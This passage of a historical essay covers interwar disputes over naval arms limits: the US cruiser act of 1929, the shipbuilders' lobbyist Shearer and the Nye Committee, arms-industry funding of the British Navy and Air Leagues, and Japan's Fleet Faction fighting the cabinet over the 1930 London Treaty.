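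The league named Britain as the rival, although American naval officers were planning for a war against Japan. Fanning gives two reasons. Japan had a smaller navy, so comparison with it was a weak argument for a large American one. Hostility to Japan was also strongest on the West Coast, where people already supported the navy.

Naming Britain also suited the mood after Geneva. The Naval Institute's article presented even the Washington Treaty as a British success. In its account, Britain could no longer afford to outbuild the United States, so it encouraged the American public to demand a conference, where the Americans scrapped their new battleships and got no limit on British cruisers. The article was right about the cruisers, but it left out Americans who had wanted disarmament for their own reasons, including businessmen who hoped for lower taxes.

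By 1927 those businessmen had less to gain from disarmament. Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon had helped get tax cuts through Congress in 1926 without any new disarmament agreement. Many businessmen had also begun to value the navy for protecting overseas trade. Fanning concludes that most business groups now opposed disarmament and that navy supporters found interested audiences among them.

His evidence suggests indifference more than opposition. Small and medium-sized manufacturers paid little attention to the Geneva conference, and exporters took little notice of its failure because they thought war with Britain or Japan unlikely. Banks and financial firms followed the subject more closely and were the most critical, but they objected to how the administration had handled the conference. A month before it opened, Thomas Lamont, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan, did not mention disarmament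 in his address to the annual convention of the US Chamber of Commerce. The change still hurt the peace groups, because most business leaders no longer cared enough to help them.

### The Anglo-French compromise

The big-navy campaign got its best material from a joint proposal for naval limits that the British and French governments agreed on in the summer of 1928. The proposal would have limited cruisers with guns of seven inches or more and submarines over 600 tons, with equal strength for all the great powers in both classes. It would have left cruisers with smaller guns unlimited.

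To Americans, the Anglo-French agreement looked like the British position at Geneva with French support. It restricted the eight-inch cruisers that the US Navy wanted but not the six-inch cruisers that Britain preferred. News of it also leaked in Paris before the British sent the terms to Washington, so it looked like a secret deal. Admiral Hilary Jones, one of the navy's main advisers on disarmament, warned that the United States must not "close the spigot and leave the bunghole open". Within days, Secretary of State Frank Kellogg decided that the "best answer" was to pass the naval bill as soon as possible. The Americans rejected the proposal in September.

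Some British officials had predicted this reaction. American peace workers saw the damage at once. Morgan told a British colleague that the agreement had made the navy's case "infinitely stronger". Oswald Garrison Villard, the pacifist editor of The Nation, wrote to Ramsay MacDonald that everyone in Washington expected the cruiser bill to pass in a rush, "just to give the Britishers what's coming to them".

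### The Senate votes

By late December 1928 the bill's opponents were unlikely to stop it. Until then they had concentrated on getting the Senate to approve the Kellogg–Briand Pact first. Now, according to the press report *U.S. Naval Bill*, they hoped at least to reduce the number of ships. In January there were reports of a filibuster, an attempt to prevent a vote by prolonging the debate. The Senate refused to cut the number of cruisers from fifteen to nine.

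It also refused Coolidge's request to let him decide when construction should begin, according to *The Naval Race*, another report from Washington. The bill provided for five cruisers in each of the fiscal years 1929, 1930 and 1931, and the carrier in 1931. The president could suspend the work only if the United States signed a new agreement on naval limits. The House had added a clause inviting him to call another disarmament conference, as it had with every such bill since 1922.

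The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 12. Voteview's *70th Congress > Senate > Vote 152* dates the vote to 4 February 1929, while newspapers gave the 5th. The House accepted the Senate's amendments without a recorded vote, and Coolidge signed the bill on 13 February.

Britten celebrated by calling British naval building "a distinct menace to the balance of the world" in a statement reported in *Naval Amenities*. He also claimed that every country except the United States had violated the principles of the Washington Treaty and left the American navy far behind the 5:5:3 ratio. Like Gardiner, he was applying the battleship ratio to cruisers.

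### Why did it pass?

The failure at Geneva was probably the main reason. Charles Abernathy of North Carolina told the House that he would have voted against new ships until the conference failed. Allen Treadway of Massachusetts said that if other countries would not accept American views, the United States was "practically forced to keep up with whatever programs they may set up". Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but these men were explaining a change of position, and the failure at Geneva was the obvious cause.

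The Geneva conference also changed Coolidge's position on cruisers. Before it, he had tried to delay building them to encourage an agreement. Afterwards he supported the largest program in over a decade, and on Armistice Day 1928 he publicly called for a bigger navy. That December, William Castle, then an assistant secretary of state, described him as disgusted with the conference and "bitterly anti-British". The president's support made it much easier for Republicans to vote for the bill, though he disliked its fixed dates until the end.

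The House passed the bill, by almost five to one, four months before news of the Anglo-French compromise leaked, so the compromise cannot explain that vote. It may have mattered more in the Senate, where members who might have accepted nine cruisers as a gesture to Britain had less reason to do so after that summer.

Dorothy Detzer, who ran the American branch of the Women's International League, blamed divisions in the peace movement, reporting that the groups had worked well together until they began to disagree about tactics. In March 1928 she had complained that Libby was too absorbed in fighting the naval bill to work for the Kellogg–Briand Pact as well. The church groups, by contrast, supported the pact and then had too little time left to organize against the cruisers. The two campaigns were hard to combine. Senator Pat Harrison of Mississippi asked why the country should hold a peace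 pact in one hand and "a bundle of explosives" in the other, but Kellogg feared that linking the bill to the pact would defeat the pact.

Detzer also blamed shipbuilders who needed contracts. Fanning thinks she underestimated the effect of Geneva and the Anglo-French agreement, and the Senate's 68 to 12 vote supports him. Better organization by opponents would not have defeated the bill, although it might have improved the chances of a cut to nine ships.

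The evidence for Gardiner's influence is weaker still. His campaign began after the House had voted, so it cannot explain that majority. The Senate moved from 44–22 against the bill in May to 68–12 in favour, but if the May vote was about going home, the change doesn't prove that he converted anyone. He repeatedly gave senators the navy's figures while Libby and Detzer were pressing them to cut the bill, and this may have helped to keep the number of cruisers at fifteen. But Fanning names no senator whose vote Gardiner changed.

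### A split decision

In February 1928 the peace groups won the argument over the size of the program, but in February 1929 the big-navy side prevailed on whether to build. Britten was confident in January 1928 that Congress would pay for the whole program, and the committee insisted on a timetable for it. Both facts count against the possibility that the navy asked for 71 ships expecting to get far fewer, which would make the peace groups' victory less significant.

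The big-navy side also kept the ships that mattered most to it. The new cruisers were the large, eight-inch-gun type over which the Geneva conference had broken down, and they raised the number Congress had authorized from eight to twenty-three. The act also set dates for building them. Big-navy congressmen had spent years watching Coolidge approve ships on paper and then postpone them, so they may have preferred fifteen cruisers on a schedule to twenty-five without one. Wilbur's original plan would have let a president suspend the work at any time, but the final act required a treaty first.

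That condition still gave the peace groups something to work for. Kellogg thought the act would bring the navy to 300,000 tons of cruisers, the most the Americans had proposed at Geneva, so a new agreement could lower the total. The London Treaty soon did this for heavy cruisers, with a limit of eighteen that left room for only ten of the fifteen in the act. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* records that in April 1931 the General Board was still asking for money to start one of them.

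## Did shipbuilders and arms makers pay for the campaigns?

Dorothy Detzer blamed the cruiser act of 1929 on shipbuilders who needed contracts. Other critics suspected that arms makers paid for much of the big-navy campaign, and that their money shaped what campaigners said and changed what governments did. Firms certainly gave money, to a lobbyist in the United States and to both service leagues in Britain. In a few cases they also helped decide who campaigned and on what. The evidence that they changed a treaty or a building program is very weak, although the American lobbyist boasted of doing both.

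### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

William B. Shearer arrived in Washington in 1924 as a naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* describes a big man with a booming voice who entertained generously and stopped congressmen in the Capitol corridors to demand more ships. That year he sued to stop the navy from sinking the battleship Washington, as the 1922 treaty required. He lost, and later admitted that the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst had paid his costs. He then released what he said were naval secrets, including a war game in which the British fleet destroyed the American one in eighty minutes. He said the information came from officers' private letters, and the Secretary of the Navy ordered an inquiry into the leak.

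Shearer was campaigning for a bigger navy about two years before the shipbuilders hired him. He hated Britain, the League of Nations, pacifism and communism, and was hostile to Jews and Asians. In 1926 he published a novel about a Japanese plot to crush the United States.

Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding, and American Brown Boveri, which owned New York Shipbuilding, first hired Shearer in 1926 to promote American merchant shipping. Orders fell sharply that year, and according to Fanning, the firms calculated that limits on cruisers might cost them as much as $54 million. On 17 March 1927, executives from Bethlehem and New York Shipbuilding met Shearer and hired him for the Geneva conference.

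Shearer went to Geneva with press credentials from the New York Daily News and gave reporters a daily bulletin attacking the British position. He took his tables of tonnage and gun sizes from a booklet by the General Board, which he let other journalists use. Many of them suspected he worked for arms manufacturers. But in a letter from Geneva to the secretary of the Church Peace Union, which Time printed, he wrote that he did not represent "any company of any kind".

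The British delegation was suspicious too, and asked London for any police file on him, which Scotland Yard sent. The British showed the file to Hugh Gibson, the head of the American delegation, before he answered a question from Secretary of State Kellogg about reports of steel lobbyists at the conference. Gibson replied that he knew of nobody there with such connections.

### The lawsuit

Shearer exposed the arrangement himself in the summer of 1929, when he sued the three companies for unpaid fees. The people involved gave different accounts of how much they had already paid him.

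| Who gave the figure | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bethlehem Steel | Promoting merchant shipping, from December 1926 | $7,500 |
| Bethlehem Steel | The Geneva conference | $25,000 |
| Clinton Bardo, New York Shipbuilding | All payments by the three companies | about $46,750 |
| Shearer | All payments he had received | $51,230 |
| Shearer | What the companies still owed him | $257,655 |

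The two fees Bethlehem acknowledged add up to $32,500, at least $14,000 less than either total. Part of the difference may be the $6,000 or more that Shearer received late in 1928, which Fanning calls "hush money".

President Hoover, who was then preparing for the London conference, used the lawsuit to object to secret attempts by companies with a financial interest in warships to influence the public or officials. In *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, Hoover (1929) said he could not believe that the companies' responsible directors had taken part, but called on them to explain. He accepted that any American could campaign openly for a larger navy.

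Eugene Grace, the president of Bethlehem Steel, replied that he and his chairman, Charles Schwab, had not heard of Shearer until December 1927. They then learned that S. W. Wakeman, a vice-president of their shipbuilding company, had helped hire him as an "observer". Bardo gave the same explanation, saying that his company had needed information from Geneva that the newspapers did not report, and that any propaganda was Shearer's own idea. Senator Borah asked whether the shipbuilders were "living in an intellectual cave".

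Grace and Schwab may not have known. That is much harder to believe of the men who hired Shearer, because they had already paid him to promote merchant shipping, and his naval campaigns had been in the newspapers since 1924. Grace wrote that he "soon ascertained" that Shearer had been a propagandist for years.

Grace also said he had ended Shearer's employment on principle. Shearer told the Senate a different story, according to *Naval Propagandist*. He said Bardo had told him that Kellogg had ordered Bethlehem to get rid of him, or the Justice Department would reopen a $15 million case against the company. The government did have a long dispute with Bethlehem over wartime ship contracts, so such a threat is possible, but Shearer's evidence was secondhand.

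A subcommittee of three senators investigated the affair. Its hearings ran from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930, according to the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930). Schwab told the senators that hiring Shearer had been very unwise. Bardo testified that American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 to help pass the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, about three times what Shearer received in total. This suggests the shipbuilders cared more about support for merchant shipping than about naval publicity.

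Some supporters of a big navy wanted the inquiry to go further. Richard Washburn Child, a former ambassador to Italy, asked Borah to investigate church and pacifist lobbies that did not disclose where their money came from.

Fanning finds that the affair did much to turn newspapers and Congress against arms builders and the big-navy side, a few months before the London conference. Hoover had encouraged Congress to investigate, telling his Secretary of State that the case could be a "useful public example". The affair also seems to have hurt the National Security League, for which Shearer had made radio broadcasts. The league had been gaining members as Hoover pressed for disarmament, but its membership fell after the investigation, even though investigators found no strong ties between Shearer and its founder.

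### Did Shearer wreck the conference?

Shearer's own account varied. Time's *Arson* quotes him as saying he had spent sums "well up in six figures" to "break up" the Geneva conference. He also said the three companies had paid him only $51,230, in which case most of that money cannot have come from them. He was more modest before the senators, agreeing that he had used his brains and ability to get out the facts. He added that he had also used naval intelligence about British plans.

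Wythe Williams of the New York Times thought observers at Geneva would say "he earned his money" if the companies had hired Shearer to help wreck the conference. But Williams was hardly impartial. He had helped Shearer get his press credentials and had printed Shearer's charge that Britain already exceeded its battleship limit, which drew an official British protest.

Fanning concludes that Shearer "made little real difference" to the negotiations, and the evidence supports him. Shearer took his technical case from the American navy's General Board, so he was giving reporters arguments that the American delegates already knew. Rear-Admiral Frank Schofield, one of the delegation's naval advisers, noted after a dinner that Shearer had done all the talking. Shearer also missed the biggest leak of the conference, when French journalists revealed how many tons of cruisers the British wanted. The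 State Department later investigated and found that he had little influence on the delegation. The department had an obvious interest in clearing its own people, but the course of the talks also suggests that his influence was small.

In mid-July 1927, for example, British and Japanese negotiators produced a compromise that would have allowed the United States and Britain twelve heavy cruisers each. Schofield rewrote the American delegation's cable to Washington, leaving out the arguments for concessions, and President Coolidge refused to compromise. In London, Admiral Beatty and Winston Churchill persuaded the cabinet to insist on six-inch guns for the smaller cruisers. Schofield told a colleague that, rather than sacrifice national interests, "we could quite well afford to break up the conference". These men did not need a publicist's influence to take these positions on cruisers.

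Shearer probably made the atmosphere worse. The press report *Against Britain* summarizes a 1929 letter to The Times in which William Bridgeman, one of the two chief British delegates, complained of "gross misrepresentation." He recalled that his statement accepting the American claim to parity had been deliberately distorted. But Bridgeman had caused some of the confusion himself. At a press conference in Geneva, he had insisted on seventy British cruisers and questioned whether the Americans needed heavy ones, and reporters understandably took this as a retreat from parity.

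Shearer claimed credit for the cruiser act as well. In March 1929 he wrote to Homer Ferguson, the president of Newport News Shipbuilding, that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the bill's progress in the Senate. The letter, quoted in *American Shipbuilders*, is poor evidence because Shearer wanted more money from the companies and so had reason to exaggerate. The failure at Geneva and the Anglo-French compromise explain the vote of 68 to 12 much better.

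### What the Nye Committee found

The Senate began a much broader investigation of arms makers in 1934 under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. The Boston Public Library's guide to the inquiry credits Detzer with helping persuade him to start it.

The Nye Committee had strong evidence on profits. Its *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) used the shipbuilders' own figures to show that they made profits of 21.8 to 36.9 per cent on six cruisers. The committee estimated that government navy yards could have built cruisers for about $2.1 million less in 1927. It also found very little real competition. When the navy asked for bids on two cruisers in 1929, none of the three big yards bid for both. This evidence helps explain why the companies wanted more cruisers, but it doesn't show that lobbying led the government to order them.

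In its general findings, the Nye Committee (1936) said there was no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and that some companies had opposed almost all of them. The first claim is a little too sweeping, since Schwab had publicly approved of the government's course at the Washington conference in 1921. The second had good evidence behind it. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of Bath Iron Works, a Maine shipyard, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a New York Herald Tribune story warning of war with Japan, although the Herald Tribune had already thoroughly discredited the story's source. The publisher ran the story, and the shipbuilder thanked him.

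Chemical companies had done something similar before the Washington conference, which also discussed poison gas. An agent of the du Pont company, using a false name, wrote news stories meant to convince Americans that Britain and France were building large gas factories.

The committee was less convincing about Geneva. It pointed out that Shearer claimed credit for the conference's failure, then described the arms makers as "cocky with their success" there, as if his claim were true. It also argued that a successful conference would have "materially" cut the $53,744,000 in cruiser orders that the three big yards had just received. That is doubtful, because Congress had authorized only eight of the large cruisers by then and the American delegation wanted to be allowed many more. Even the Anglo-Japanese compromise would have allowed twelve. The shipbuilders still had good reason to want the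 talks to fail, because an agreement could have prevented later orders, including some of the fifteen cruisers in the 1929 act.

The committee also reported that the shipbuilders had paid Shearer into 1929 and that the navy did not deny he had confidential documents at Geneva. When the scandal broke, Shearer himself told reporters that naval officers had supplied his data (*Shearer Patriot, Not Propagandist*), which fits the committee's report about the documents. Apparently the shipbuilders paid for his time and the navy supplied much of his material, so not everything he said was the companies' invention.

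The committee admitted that its evidence did not show that arms makers had started wars on their own, but it thought it dangerous to leave them free to "goad and frighten nations".

Shearer worked directly for the companies, so his fees do not show who paid for the Navy League of the United States. In 1931 Time described the league's donors as civilians and retired naval officers, a description that could easily include shipping and steel executives. But the league had its own reasons for wanting ships, and its president, Gardiner, had made his money in utilities.

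### The British inquiry

The American revelations increased pressure for an inquiry in Britain, where public opinion was already hostile to arms makers. In the LNU's Peace Ballot, a huge unofficial poll, about 90 per cent of those who answered the question on the arms trade wanted an international ban on making and selling arms for private profit. The Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms held twenty-two public sessions in 1935 and 1936. Its main task was to decide whether only the state should make and sell weapons.

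The commission had much weaker powers than Nye's committee. It could not put witnesses on oath or compel them to appear, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), a history of the inquiry. Critics feared from the start that it would be too weak. In March 1935, Lord Marley asked in the House of Lords whether it would be able to make government departments produce their documents, according to the UK Parliament record. The commission relied heavily on scandals that the Americans had uncovered and on what British firms and societies chose to tell it.

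The leagues' most persistent critic was Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician and a leading figure in the LNU. He gave evidence to the commission and in 1936 published a book, *The Private Manufacture of Armaments*, which attacked "patriotic" societies for serving the arms trade. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* quotes him as saying that the leagues preached "great armaments". He wanted the Air League to publish the names of its members, subscribers and donors, and to cut all its ties with the military aircraft industry.

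### Aircraft makers and the Air League

Noel-Baker's case was much stronger against the Air League than against the Navy League. In his best example, the aircraft manufacturer Frederick Handley Page promised the Air League £5,000 a year for two years if it appointed P. R. C. Groves as secretary general and gave him a free hand. Handley Page insisted that this put no conditions on the league's policy, and the executive committee accepted. One member, Sir Edmund Bartley-Denniss, objected and was probably the one who told The Times. After the newspaper published the story, Handley Page withdrew the money.

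Noel-Baker saw this simply as £10,000 to create support for more military aircraft. Handley Page's defence was weak, because choosing the man who runs a campaign is an effective way to choose its policy. But Groves was already an influential writer on air power and did not need a manufacturer to persuade him. He was also appointed even though the league did not receive the money.

A later case is more damaging. During the World Disarmament Conference, Sir John Siddeley, head of the aircraft and engine maker Armstrong Siddeley, suggested that the Air League might act to protect "British air interests". The league then appointed J. A. Chamier, a former technical director in the Vickers aircraft group, as secretary general, and Siddeley paid part of his salary. Chamier led the campaign against an air police force.

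The league had already told every MP in late 1932 that it opposed air disarmament, so Siddeley did not create that opposition. His money made it better organized and probably more persistent.

The Air League had many other links with the industry. It received money from Vickers-Armstrong and Imperial Chemical Industries, carried aircraft advertisements in its journal and invited Sir Basil Zaharoff, Europe's most notorious arms dealer, to become an honorary vice-president. It argued that some people interested in aviation would naturally be aircraft makers, and that it was "not militaristic but realistic". In 1932 it responded to the criticism by barring anyone actively connected with an aircraft manufacturer from its executive committee and asking four men to resign. Siddeley's contribution to Chamier's salary shows that this rule did not keep industrial money out.

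Noel-Baker thought that the league's propaganda had helped cause a great increase in air armaments, and the league itself claimed some of the credit. In 1934 it also took thirty MPs on a visit to the Bristol Aeroplane Company, only weeks before the government announced a larger air force. Ministers already had stronger reasons to expand the force, including Germany's departure from the disarmament conference the previous autumn, though the timing of the visit looks suspicious.

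### What the Navy League refused, and what it took

The Navy League tried harder to stay financially independent. It turned down a plan to pay for its lectures with money from shipbuilding, steel and arms firms. Sir Charles Craven, the managing director of Vickers, told the Royal Commission that Vickers-Armstrong had offered subscriptions to both leagues and that both had refused. The Navy League's general secretary, G. O. Stephenson, said that if it accepted such subscriptions, its members "would not feel themselves entirely free" to form their own opinions.

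The league did not keep to this principle. Lord Lloyd later discovered that it had been receiving money from Vickers, and from Craven personally. He was furious, and told the executive committee that he had never been so badly let down in his career. At the same meeting the league decided to return £100 to Imperial Chemical Industries because the company made armaments. Lloyd's reaction suggests that he had believed the league took no arms money.

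He was less strict about the Sea Cadet Corps, which trained boys for the league. The corps accepted contributions from Vickers, and Lloyd asked Craven for more. The league also used lantern slides from Vickers in its lectures and printed arms makers' advertisements in its journal. These arrangements made its refusal of subscriptions less meaningful, since money for the cadets could free other funds for campaigning.

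Several prominent members also sat on company boards. Lord Sydenham, the deputy president, was a director of the arms maker Armstrong Whitworth, and Leo Amery joined the board of the warship builder Cammell Laird in 1933. Patrick Hannon became a director of the Birmingham Small Arms company in 1925, three years after leading the revolt against the league's support for naval limits.

These links do not explain the league's policy very well. The league had demanded more ships since the 1890s, and shipbuilders benefited from its publicity whether or not they paid for it. Money most clearly influenced the league in 1922, when donors failed to rescue its leaders who favored naval limits, but there is no evidence that arms firms organized this.

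The Royal Commission accepted part of Noel-Baker's argument. In its report, it expressed concern that arms firms were using societies such as the Air League to exert "indirect influence in favour of increased national armaments". But it proposed no concrete action against private manufacturers, which probably suited the government. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* finds that policymakers rarely accepted the public's view that the private arms trade was immoral.

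Noel-Baker did not change his mind either. In the late 1970s he still called the two leagues "militarist saboteurs".

### Lady Houston's money

The Navy League's largest known gifts in the 1930s came from Lady Houston, the wealthy owner of the right-wing Saturday Review. She gave £5,000 to the Sea Cadet Corps early in the decade and £10,000 to the league in 1936 for a national propaganda campaign. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* quotes her complaint that Ramsay MacDonald had "treacherously wasted" millions on peace conferences. The motor manufacturer Lord Nuffield also supported the cadets and gave money to Oswald Mosley's New Party.

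These were large sums for a society that normally relied on subscriptions, small donations and fundraising. Lady Houston's £10,000 was about five times the guarantees the league had needed to avoid liquidation in 1922. In 1931, at the height of the Depression, the league stated in its annual report that some members had reduced their subscriptions or stopped paying them.

Lady Houston's gift let the league campaign more but does not seem to have given her control of what it said. She wanted Lloyd to replace Stanley Baldwin and offered £100,000 to support a bid for the leadership, but Lloyd still took care that the league's campaign did not embarrass the government. Her gift also came too late to make much difference to naval limits, because Japan was already leaving the treaty system.

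## Who organized against naval limits in Japan, and how did they prevail?

The leading opponents of naval limits in Japan were admirals on active service, unlike the British and American navy leagues, which worked from outside the government and so needed donors. The admirals lost in 1930, when a civilian cabinet signed the London Treaty over their objections. In 1934 the government adopted their policy and gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty.

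### The Fleet Faction

The dispute among Japanese officers began at the Washington conference between two unrelated admirals named Kato. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, accepted 60 per cent of American strength in capital ships because he wanted to avoid war with the United States. Kato Kanji, his chief naval adviser, believed that Japan had a right to equality and that even 70 per cent would be a concession. Asada describes their quarrel in a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994).

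Six months before Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, Kato Kanji, by then vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, had put his own views into a new national defence policy. The policy named the United States as the main enemy for both services and predicted that a clash would come "sooner or later", although Japan now had a treaty meant to avoid war with America.

The treaty also won followers for Kato Kanji. The navy had to cut officers, and the class that entered the Naval Academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. As commander of the Combined Fleet from 1926, Kato tried to make up for having fewer ships with relentless night exercises. After four cruisers collided in the dark in August 1927, with 120 casualties, he told his commanders that the navy must do more of this training. Officers who shared his resentment of the limits became known as the Fleet Faction.

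Kato's closest ally was Suetsugu Nobumasa, who had worked out how Japan's large submarines would wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific. By 1930 Kato was chief of the Naval General Staff and Suetsugu was his deputy. They had the support of Fleet Admiral Togo Heihachiro, who had destroyed the Russian fleet in 1905 and whom the Japanese revered as their Nelson.

Their opponents, the Treaty Faction, held the main posts in the Navy Ministry. Most had made their careers in administration, while Kato and Suetsugu had served mainly at sea and on the staff. But the two factions agreed on much. In 1928 a committee made up largely of moderates called the Washington Treaty "on the whole advantageous", because it limited two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. It also thought a ratio of 70 per cent in the smaller classes of warship "absolutely necessary". The factions differed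 mainly over whether to sign a treaty that offered less than that.

### Allies outside the navy

Kato partly blamed the result at Washington on a lack of public support. A navy committee that shared his views recommended that the navy "educate, unify, and firm up" opinion at home before the next conference. But the navy had no large organization that could do this.

The Imperial Military Reservist Association, which had branches nationwide, belonged in practice to the army. Tsuchida (2006), in *The Propaganda of the Navy in the 1930s*, explains that the army set it up in 1910 and the navy joined four years later. Former soldiers greatly outnumbered former sailors because the army conscripted its men, while the navy relied mainly on volunteers. The army also had garrisons across Japan, while the navy's bases were concentrated in a few ports. The army could use the association to spread its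 views almost anywhere, and did so on a large scale from 1931.

The army had its own reasons to oppose disarmament, since the World Disarmament Conference was going to discuss armies too. Around the time it seized Manchuria in 1931, its Fourth Division courted Hirao Hachisaburo, a prominent Osaka businessman, as part of an effort to counter public support for disarmament. Shoda's *Political activities of the 4th Division against the trend toward disarmament* describes these contacts. The effort suggests that the army did not think public opinion was already on its side.

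Japan's navy league, the Kaigun Kyokai, was small and obedient. Journalists, retired officers, businessmen and officials founded it in 1917, on Western models, to campaign for a larger fleet. They first planned a mass movement, but the fleet program was already likely to pass, and the naval authorities feared they could not control a large organization. After the Washington Conference the league had no building program to promote, so it arranged tours of warships and naval ports instead. It had only 9,652 members in 1930, and slightly fewer a year later.

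The Seiyukai, the main opposition party in 1930, opposed the London Treaty without taking orders from the navy. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions favoring / opposing the conclusion* of the treaty lists the party's leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and another prominent member, Hatoyama Ichiro, among the opponents. In 1921 a Seiyukai prime minister, Hara, had agreed to the Washington conference, and Fanning shows that he hoped to use it to strengthen civilian control over the armed forces. The military chiefs' right to appeal directly to the emperor weakened any cabinet. But in 1930 Hara's successors in the party defended that right, mainly because it gave them a way to attack the government.

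Nationalist societies also had their own aims. Their most important link to the admirals was Hiranuma Kiichiro, vice-president of the Privy Council, a body of senior imperial advisers that reviewed treaties. He led the Kokuhonsha, a nationalist society with members in both the army and navy. He hoped to become prime minister and needed the admirals at least as much as they needed him.

### The treaty's supporters

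In February 1930, while the London conference was meeting, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi and his Minseito party won a general election. Hamaguchi wanted to cut spending and cooperate with Britain and the United States, and he needed a naval treaty for both. Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the emperor on choosing prime ministers, supported him. So did other senior figures at court and most of the large newspapers.

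The treaty's supporters could also build on an earlier campaign. In 1921 the politician Ozaki Yukio had argued for naval limits in the press and in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and Fanning credits him with persuading more politicians to call for talks with Washington. The peace societies were weaker allies because they relied on businessmen and the Foreign Ministry for much of their money, so they could do little if a later government turned against the treaties.

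Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, argues that the disagreement between Hamaguchi and Kato went well beyond budgets and ships to how Japan should deal with the United States and China, and what kind of country it should become. Kato's own words support this. He told ministers that only Japanese armament restrained American ambitions in China, and in February 1930 he wrote that the real issue was no longer naval power but "national prestige and credibility". Better terms on a few cruisers would probably not have satisfied him for long.

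### How the cabinet won in 1930

Hamaguchi and the navy began with the same negotiating position. On 26 November 1929 his cabinet adopted the demand for 70 per cent, along with 78,000 tons of submarines. Kato called 70 per cent a matter of "life or death" for the navy and said he would prefer no treaty to a lower figure.

Hamaguchi chose a former prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro, as his chief delegate. Wakatsuki thought it unwise to insist on 70 per cent and would have settled for 65 or 67. The navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, also went to London, and Hamaguchi took charge of the ministry in his absence. Kato trusted neither delegate, so he helped arrange for his friend Admiral Abo Kiyokazu to go with them as senior naval adviser. On 5 February Kato asked Abo to send home "more and more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression". He wrote that these would stir up the public and force the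 government to take a harder line.

On 13 March the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, and an American senator, David Reed, worked out the compromise that went into the treaty. Japan would have 60 per cent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers and almost 70 per cent overall, and the United States would delay three of its ships. Japan could have as many submarines as the United States, about a third less than it wanted. Wakatsuki cabled that he saw no prospect of anything better.

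Kato compared the offer to a pie crust without a filling. The comparison was unfair on cruisers, because the American delay would keep Japan near 70 per cent until 1936. His case on submarines was better, because his war plan required a fixed number of them to attack the American battle fleet, and parity with the United States did not provide that number. Even Vice-Admiral Sakonji Seizo, a moderate on Wakatsuki's staff, opposed the terms. When a Finance Ministry official in the delegation brought up the cost of warships, Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened him with "a smack in the face".

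Kato spent more than an hour on 19 March trying to change Hamaguchi's mind. Six days later Hamaguchi told naval leaders that he would not let the conference fail, even if he lost his office or his life. On 27 March Emperor Hirohito asked him to conclude the treaty quickly in the interest of world peace, and Hamaguchi did not waver after that. Takarabe, who had reluctantly signed a cable recommending the compromise, now urged the government to hold out. The cabinet accepted the terms anyway, and its instructions reached London on 1 April. Kato had asked to see the emperor before the instructions went out, but court officials put off his audience until the next day.

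The delegates signed the treaty on 22 April. The head of the Tokyo police later told Vice-Minister Yamanashi Katsunoshin, who had managed the navy for Hamaguchi, that he was lucky to be alive.

### Who could decide the size of the navy?

Kato's supporters now accused the cabinet of usurping the right of supreme command. Article 11 of the constitution gave the emperor command of the army and navy, and Article 12 gave him the power to fix their organization and peacetime strength. By custom, the chiefs of staff advised him on command without going through the cabinet. The constitution had no rule on who should advise him on the size of the forces.

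Hamaguchi's side answered that deciding the level of naval armament was the cabinet's job. Rear-Admiral Hori Teikichi, who ran the Navy Ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau, regarded armament as a political question because it required budget money. The Fleet Faction replied that the number of ships determined which operations the navy could carry out, so the cabinet needed the consent of the Naval General Staff.

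The cabinet's view was more workable, because a veto for the chief of staff would have kept Japan from ever signing a naval limit that its own war planners disliked. But the complaint about procedure had some basis. Yamanashi himself believed that the ministry and the staff had to agree on armament plans, and the cabinet had gone ahead without Kato's clear consent. According to the National Diet Library, people thought at one point that Kato had accepted the compromise, but he then submitted a report against it to the emperor.

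The Seiyukai took up the charge when the Diet met in April. *Japan and Naval Pact* (Taranaki Daily News, 1930), a cable dated 1 May, called the cabinet's independence from the naval staff the most important step yet toward ending the army and navy's political domination, and said influential progressives throughout the country supported Hamaguchi. With his new majority, he survived the session easily.

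Kato resigned in June, but his side still won a concession. On 23 July the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers, advised the emperor that the navy opposed continuing the treaty after 1936. The emperor had tried to keep the navy's view from binding Japan at the next conference. Suetsugu was already telling Kato that they had to force the treaty's "abrogation".

The Privy Council was the last obstacle. Its members questioned Takarabe closely about the right of supreme command, and its president, Kuratomi Yuzaburo, kept a detailed account. But the cabinet, backed by Saionji, the court and public opinion, made the council give way. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October.

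The cabinet had promised to make up for weaknesses in Japan's defences if the economy allowed, which led to a quarrel over money. The navy asked for 500 million yen and would not go below 378 million. *Katō's final years*, a chapter of a biography of the admiral, says this dispute also became public before the two sides compromised. Katō's successor, Taniguchi Naomi, was a moderate but also pressed for the money. The new vice-minister complained that with so little the navy could move "neither hand nor foot".

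Kawada concludes that party government was working under Hamaguchi, because his cabinet had prevailed over the navy and the Privy Council. That is true of the formal institutions, but the cabinet could not protect its members from violence. On 14 November 1930 a young nationalist named Sagoya shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and Hamaguchi died of the wound in August 1931.

### Manchuria and the killing of Inukai

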